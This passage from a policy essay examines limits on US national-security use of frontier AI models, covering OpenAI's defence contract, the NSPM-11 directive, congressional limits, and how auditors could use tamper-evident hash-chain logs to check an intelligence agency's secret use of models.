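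OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. This claim has some merit on surveillance. Wording that OpenAI added on 2 March forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and explicitly covers purchased personal data, which was Amodei's main example. The ban also isn't limited to mass surveillance. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could exclude information that an agency picks up while looking for something else. The department could also argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to what is already illegal.

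The weapons clause is weaker because it applies only where a law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. Warren notes that no law forbids the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and NSPM-11 ordered the department to update it within 90 days. OpenAI says its contract is tied to the rules as they stood when it signed. But the published text gives a date only for Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing rather than human control.

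OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract wording. The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on board. The company also runs its own filters and has cleared engineers working with the military. These arrangements could catch misuse that would go unnoticed under a usage policy alone, if the engineers see the relevant work and can report it. Outsiders can't judge how well they work, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the contract before releasing it to The Intercept. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but their classified-network contracts, which The Intercept was still waiting for, may have one.

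OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. That would stop future misuse but wouldn't undo past misuse. The March update also says that intelligence agencies "like the NSA" may not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, so the published limits don't necessarily apply to the agency with the most to gain from early access.

### The June directive

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires agencies to give their national security staff the best frontier models "without delay". It also makes it harder for suppliers to impose limits, because agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to "prevent use of" a system that the military depends on. The directive doesn't specify whether a usage policy or a trained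 refusal counts as preventing use, but an official could reasonably read it that way.

The same policy's ban on unapproved changes could affect OpenAI. In February, OpenAI said that it kept "full discretion" over its safeguards and would update its filters to enforce its limits. If a new filter counts as a material change, OpenAI may now need approval from the customer the filter is meant to restrict.

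There is a good reason for the rule, since a commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to be sure the developer won't suddenly change it. But a narrower rule could have prevented that, for example by requiring the developer to give notice before any change and to keep the old version running until the operation was over.

EPIC, a privacy group, points out that the Biden administration's framework, which NSPM-11 replaced, banned certain uses and required extra scrutiny for others. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because both directives make commanders responsible for how their staff use AI (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Both views can be right, because NSPM-11 kept the principle that a human must answer for each use but dropped the list of forbidden uses. It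 also ordered a new governance policy by 3 September, along with a classified annex, so some of the new limits may be secret.

Executive Order 14409 offers citizens even less protection. Its only basis for limiting what an agency does with a model is the word "use", which appears between "intellectual-property protection" and "nondisclosure", so it reads most naturally as a protection for the developer. It could stop an agency from training a rival model on the model's answers or showing the model to a competitor. A developer could also ask for a term against domestic surveillance, but the order doesn't require the government to accept one, and people under surveillance would have no part in the negotiation.

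### Whether a company should have a veto

The first argument against company limits concerns accountability, since voters can't remove Amodei. A company that decides which lawful operations its software will support is making public policy, and it may do so for commercial or political reasons. A later limit might be one most citizens dislike, such as a refusal to help investigate the company's investors. Some critics of military AI share this worry. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that it was troubling for corporations to make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

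Anthropic's defenders can answer that refusing to sell something isn't a veto if the buyer can buy from another company. The Pentagon did so, and Michael said that soldiers liked the replacements better. As Lawfare put it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". This answer is stronger now that eight companies have agreements than it was in February, when the military had only one model on its classified networks. But Anthropic's refusal also protects fewer people now, because the military has other models to use.

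A company that refuses a use in advance gives officials time to find another supplier or ask Congress for clearer authority. Switching off a system in the middle of an operation is more dangerous because it could lead to deaths, and a government is entitled to guard against it. The supply-chain designation treated a company's open refusal as evidence that it might one day switch off a system mid-operation.

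"Any lawful use" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. Agencies treat buying Americans' location data without a warrant as lawful, and AI makes that data far more revealing than it was when Congress last considered the rules. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although the Constitution also protects many non-citizens. If the executive branch decides for itself what the law allows, a contract for all lawful uses largely lets the agency decide how it may use the model.

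A company's refusal to allow a use is easiest to defend when no legislature has considered that use. The refusal then delays the use while elected representatives decide. If Congress had openly debated the use and permitted it with safeguards, the company could still decline to take part, as any supplier can, but it would have a much weaker claim to be protecting democracy. By that test, Anthropic had a good case for refusing the mass analysis of bought data. Its case on autonomous weapons rested more on engineering, since the developer probably knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does.

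### Limits written by Congress

A statute would avoid the main objections to both sides, because elected representatives would set the limit and officials could not drop it by changing suppliers. It would also cover models that no company controls. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to adapt open-source models and lets them build their own in some cases. Neither a contract with Anthropic nor its usage policy could restrict how agencies use those models.

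Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into the annual defence and intelligence bills, including its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised rules on autonomous weapons. This would make the rules harder for a later president to withdraw. But a ban on unlawful surveillance covers only what is already illegal, so it wouldn't settle whether an agency may buy a city's location records and use a model to profile the residents.

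A useful clause would describe the conduct it restricts. For example, it might require an agency to get a court order before it uses AI and data it has bought to profile more than 1,000 people in the United States in a year. Applying the limit to the agency's total for the year would stop officials from splitting a large search into batches that each fall below it. The 1,000 figure is arbitrary, and a low limit could obstruct a real terrorism inquiry, so the clause would need an emergency exception with a deadline for going to court afterwards.

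Congress has come closest to such a limit with the House's 2024 bill to bar many government data purchases. Congress could try to add limits to the coming year's defence bill, but that bill may also have to carry the renewal of Section 702, and a fight over new limits could sink either effort. Congress would also be legislating with little information. In her letter, Warren requested the full text of the eight contracts and asked whether the department uses AI on bulk data about Americans and whether the agreements permit "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

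Horowitz doubts that the current administration would feel bound by every rule Congress sets. That is a reason for Congress to attach consequences to its rules, such as cutting off money for a forbidden programme, but it could do so only if it found out about the programme. Even if agencies obeyed the rules, foreign governments would gain little, because American legislators have reason to protect their constituents from the NSA but few reasons to stop it from using a new model against Chinese or Russian networks.

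## Auditing secret use

Limits on what an agency may have or do accomplish little if nobody can tell when it breaks them. In an audit, someone outside the chain of command compares what the agency did with what the rules allowed. The NSA's deputy director promised that a human would always check the agency's use of AI, but this is weaker than an audit because that person would work for the NSA.

### What an auditor needs

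The auditor needs complete records of how staff used the model. For each query, the log should show who sent it, when and why, which version of the model they used, and what it answered. The answers are needed because even a harmless request, such as "Check this program for errors", may produce a description of a way into every hospital that runs the program. If the model worked alone for hours, the log should also list each tool it used and each computer it contacted. With these records, an auditor could spot a software flaw that nobody had submitted to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

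Nobody should be able to alter these records unnoticed. The auditor needs a security clearance to read them and enough technical skill to understand them. An auditor who finds a breach must be able to publish it or stop the use, or at least tell someone who can. In 2007 a Swiss parliamentary committee used its authority to ask about cryptology, but the defence ministry left Crypto AG out of its answer, and the committee had no log to check the answer against.

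Auditors need skill because the log may be far too long to read in full. Suppose an agency sends a model 300,000 queries in 30 days, and 20 of them are about a politician's private life. An auditor who reads 3,000 queries at random has only an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20. The auditor could work much faster by extracting every name from the log and looking for people who hold or seek office, but that takes good software and perhaps another AI model.

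Even a perfect audit finds only breaches of the rules, so it wouldn't flag profiling residents with purchased data if the government's lawyers consider that lawful.

### A log that shows deletions

A hash chain makes tampering visible with little computation. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of text, and it identifies the text like a fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the hash before it, so deleting one entry changes every hash after it.

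In a toy version, the computer turns each log entry into a number. To get the entry's fingerprint, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the entry's number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. For the first entry, it uses 1 as the previous fingerprint.

| Log entry | Entry's number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint without entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test on a practice network | 412 | 443 | 443 |
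| 2. Scan of the agency's mail server | 385 | 160 | 160 |
| 3. List of people at a rally | 940 | 915 | (deleted) |
| 4. Summary of test scores | 127 | 576 | 102 |

For entry 4, the computer calculates 31 × 915 + 127 = 28,492, which leaves a remainder of 576 when divided by 997. If someone deletes entry 3, the calculation becomes 31 × 160 + 127 = 5,087, which leaves a remainder of 102.

Suppose the system sends its latest fingerprint, 576, to the auditor every evening. The agency can recalculate its whole log so that it looks consistent, but the final fingerprint will then be 102. The auditor will know that someone changed the log, though not what the missing entry contained.

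The toy version is easy to cheat, because changing the number of entry 4 from 127 to 601 would bring the final fingerprint back to 576. Real systems use hashes such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible fingerprints, and nobody has published a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint as a given one.

A hash chain can't protect an entry that someone deletes before the evening's fingerprint goes out, so shorter intervals between fingerprints are better. It also can't show that an entry is true. An analyst could describe a search for opposition organisers as a search for foreign agents, and the chain would preserve the false description.

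The most serious gap is use that never enters the log. If staff run a second copy of the model on another computer, the first copy's log will still look complete. Checking the hardware helps a little. A room of 64 AI chips running constantly for 30 days provides 46,080 chip-hours. If the log accounts for only 30,000, the agency has to explain the other 16,080, perhaps as maintenance or training. But a copy in another building wouldn't affect those figures. This is another reason to keep the weights on a company's servers, where the developer has its own log to compare with the agency's.

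### The American overseers

Four kinds of body outside the NSA's operational chain of command could audit its use of a model.

| Overseer | Whether its remit reaches early access | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Yes, including testing and hacking | Weakened by the mass dismissals of 2025 |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Yes, for all intelligence activities | Working, but dependent on briefings |
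| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Only if the model handles data collected under FISA | Working |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Mainly if the agency uses the model against terrorism | One member out of five |

The NSA's inspector general is best placed to audit the agency's secret use of AI models, because the office has cleared staff inside the agency and can examine almost any programme. The inspector general's job is less secure than it used to be, because President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful because Trump hadn't given Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. She did not reinstate the inspectors general, because he could give notice and dismiss them again. No inspector general is publicly known to have reviewed the NSA's work with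 Mythos.

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the widest powers. The law requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed", and Congress can cut off a programme's funding. But the committees often know only what an agency chooses to tell them. A 2012 internal NSA audit counted 2,776 breaches of privacy rules or legal limits in a year. According to the Washington Post, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, received the audit only after the newspaper asked her staff about it.

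Members also struggle to tell the public what they learn. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to find out how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law. He couldn't say what the interpretation was, and most people found out only when Edward Snowden leaked documents two years later.

The surveillance court has a stronger power than any of these bodies has, because it can refuse to approve an agency's procedures. That power covers a model that sorts Section 702 messages, but not one that looks for software flaws or breaks into a foreign network. The court also has no investigators. Reggie Walton, then its chief judge, said in 2013 that it had to rely on the government for accurate information.

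The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) was in by far the worst condition. Its job is to analyse and report on the executive branch's counterterrorism work, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Using a model to hack a Chinese ministry would most likely fall outside that remit. In 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democrats, including the computer scientist Edward Felten. A judge ordered the board to take back Felten and his colleague Travis LeBlanc, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the order that July.

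The board needs three members for a quorum, and LeBlanc told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that it can't conduct business without a quorum. Its staff can still write reports. A staff report in April 2026 largely praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might be making too few searches for Americans, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of the one remaining member, Beth Williams. A spokesperson replied that the full board had adopted the rules for such reports in 2024.

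Restoring the board's independence would be hard. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve (Troutman Energy Report, *Supreme Court Ends For Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). A new law to protect the board's members from dismissal would therefore probably fail. The board may also lack the tools to audit a large log. PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported no use of AI covered by federal policy and no plans for any.

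### Violations found late

Three earlier cases show how well these bodies have caught illegal or improper surveillance. The cases concern data collection rather than AI, but the same bodies would have to catch misuse of a model.

The first case came to light in 2009. The NSA was allowed to collect Americans' phone records in bulk if it searched them only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. But it also compared each day's new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 (11%) had met that standard. Judge Walton wrote that this protection had "never functioned effectively".

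In 2011 the NSA told the court that its taps on internet cables were also picking up messages between people in the United States. The agency examined a sample of about 50,000 communications, from which the court concluded that the NSA was collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. Judge John Bates found part of the programme unconstitutional and complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted substantially misrepresenting a major programme.

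The FBI committed more violations. A court opinion released in May 2023 revealed that the bureau had misused Section 702 data more than 278,000 times, mostly in 2020 and early 2021. One search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Nextgov notes that the FBI has also admitted to improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot and people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020.

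| Violation | Began | Court knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's alert list | May 2006 | January 2009 | September 2013 |
| NSA's collection of domestic messages | 2008 or earlier | May 2011 | August 2013 |
| FBI's improper searches | 2020 or earlier | By April 2022 | May 2023 |

American overseers did find these violations and changed what the agencies did. The court made the NSA tighten its procedures in 2009 and 2011. After new rules for the FBI, its recorded searches for Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, and remained far below the old level in 2025.

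But the court learned of each violation from the government's own reports, and in the NSA's cases it learned only after more than two and a half years. If AI companies released a new model every 84 days, as Anthropic did between two of its Fable models, an agency could use 11 of them in the time the alert list went unreported. An audit that slow can't prevent the misuse of a 30-day head start, although staff may behave better if they expect someone to read the log eventually.

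A later case shows how much oversight depends on internal auditors and on whether their findings reach people outside the agency. In 2016 the NSA's inspector general and compliance staff found that analysts were breaking the rules made after the 2011 case much more often than the court knew. The government didn't mention this at a hearing on 4 October and disclosed it to the court about three weeks later. The court accused it of an institutional "lack of candor". The following year the NSA ended the type of collection that had caused the most trouble.

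### The halt to CAISI's reports

Officials justify delays and secrecy partly by how dangerous they say a model is. Outsiders can check those claims against published test results, but the June 2026 order to CAISI to pause its public reports made this harder.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the order, according to the Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised. The story linked the order to concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a score seldom helps an attacker much.

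Senator Budd's office therefore sent its June letter supporting CAISI's reports to one of the people who had stopped them. The letter was also addressed to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and copied to the NSA's director. No reply has become public. On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary to provide the "specific justifications" for blocking the reports by 1 September. In November the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, ABC News reported.

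The same story's claim that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" goes too far. NIST's publication list includes several items from after the order, among them guidance on handling incidents during AI training and assessments of Chinese models. One of these assessments, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July, tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

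However, the list has no new assessment devoted to an American model. The public can learn that Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than the best American models, but CAISI has given it no report on a model the NSA may have had for weeks. Budd and Khanna were both partly concerned with Chinese AI, and Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

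Even if CAISI went back to publishing everything, it wouldn't be auditing the NSA. The tasks NIST lists for the centre include unclassified tests of companies' models, but not checks on how other agencies use those models.

The August framework, which might contain the rules an auditor would apply, has also stayed secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over it in September (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

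### Proposals for the executive order

The Federation of American Scientists has made the most specific proposals for outside checks on Executive Order 14409. The proposals respond to the NSA director's role in both setting and applying the hacking threshold.

Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, the Defense Department would choose which federally funded research centres assess models. Besides MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's centre, the federation suggests MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. The federation concedes that adding another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

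NIST would consult the NSA and CISA on the published criteria for trusted partners, which would be based on an organisation's function. A company that runs a power grid could then check whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria in an appeal.

These proposals would improve decisions about which models are dangerous and who gets them, but they would not reveal what the NSA does with a model after receiving it. A research centre could agree with the agency's test score and never learn that staff later used the model to search phone records. The same centres could audit how the agency uses the model if the government also let them read the usage log and report to Congress.

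### The log as a target

The most serious objection to keeping complete records is that they would be valuable to foreign spies. A log of an agency's queries would show whom it suspects, which networks it is trying to enter and which flaws it has found. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that Chinese hackers who broke into Google had gained access to a database with years of information about US surveillance orders. A foreign service can use such records to learn which of its agents the Americans have discovered.

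But an agency needs such records for its own security, because without them it can't tell whether one of its own staff is stealing exploits. After Snowden left with his documents, investigators struggled to work out what he had taken, partly because his workplace in Hawaii lacked up-to-date monitoring software, according to the New York Times.

An audit also doesn't require a second copy of the log, because the auditor can read it inside the agency's building and only the fingerprints leave. A spy who stole the number 576 from the toy example would learn nothing about the rally. The agency can store the most sensitive answers separately and open them only when two people agree. These precautions address most of the objection, but every additional reader is still another person a foreign service could bribe. A few auditors with full access are therefore safer than many with partial access.

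### Who should do the auditing

A developer can check how a model is used fastest, because it sees requests on its own servers as they arrive and can close the account the same day. It also knows the model well enough to recognise an attempt to get round the safeguards. But it sees little of what happens on a classified network, and it has no authority to judge whether a secret operation is lawful. It may also hesitate to accuse a large customer, particularly after what happened to Anthropic.

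Companies haven't been fully open about their own failures either. In August 2026, dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details about security incidents at the two companies. Both answered, but neither provided everything the members wanted, according to Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar was judging the answers to his own request, but a company seems unlikely to be more open about a spy agency's secrets than about its own.

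A government auditor can have clearances and the legal power to demand records, but it also matters whom the auditor answers to. An inspector general can read almost everything but works in the executive branch, which the president runs. A congressional committee is outside that branch but has fewer technical staff. CAISI has the technical staff but not a mandate to do such audits. ABC News reports that some people think CAISI's closer ties to the White House could bring it more prominence and money. Those ties would also make it a less convincing judge of the president's own agencies.

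An independent third party has the least reason to protect either side, but it depends on both for access. Britain's AISI is independent of the American government. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none. Yet *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both companies were planning to withhold new models from AISI. A private auditor of the NSA would be in an even weaker position, since the government could also withdraw the auditor's clearances.

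Payment can also compromise a third-party auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by AI companies or by firms they select. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make frontier companies use licensed auditors overseen by CAISI. As Transformer points out, the companies wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The auditors would also examine only the companies' models and not how agencies use them.

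The three could cover one another's gaps. The inspector general's staff would read the full log inside the NSA, with help from experts at a research centre. For models on a company's servers, the developer would send the number of requests and the latest fingerprint directly to the intelligence committees, so the agency couldn't shorten its log unnoticed. The committees would publish a few totals each year, such as how many people in the United States the agency had profiled with AI and how many software flaws it had found and kept secret. Congress could require all of this without revealing any targets, but it would still have to trust the agency to declare every copy of a model it runs on its own computers.
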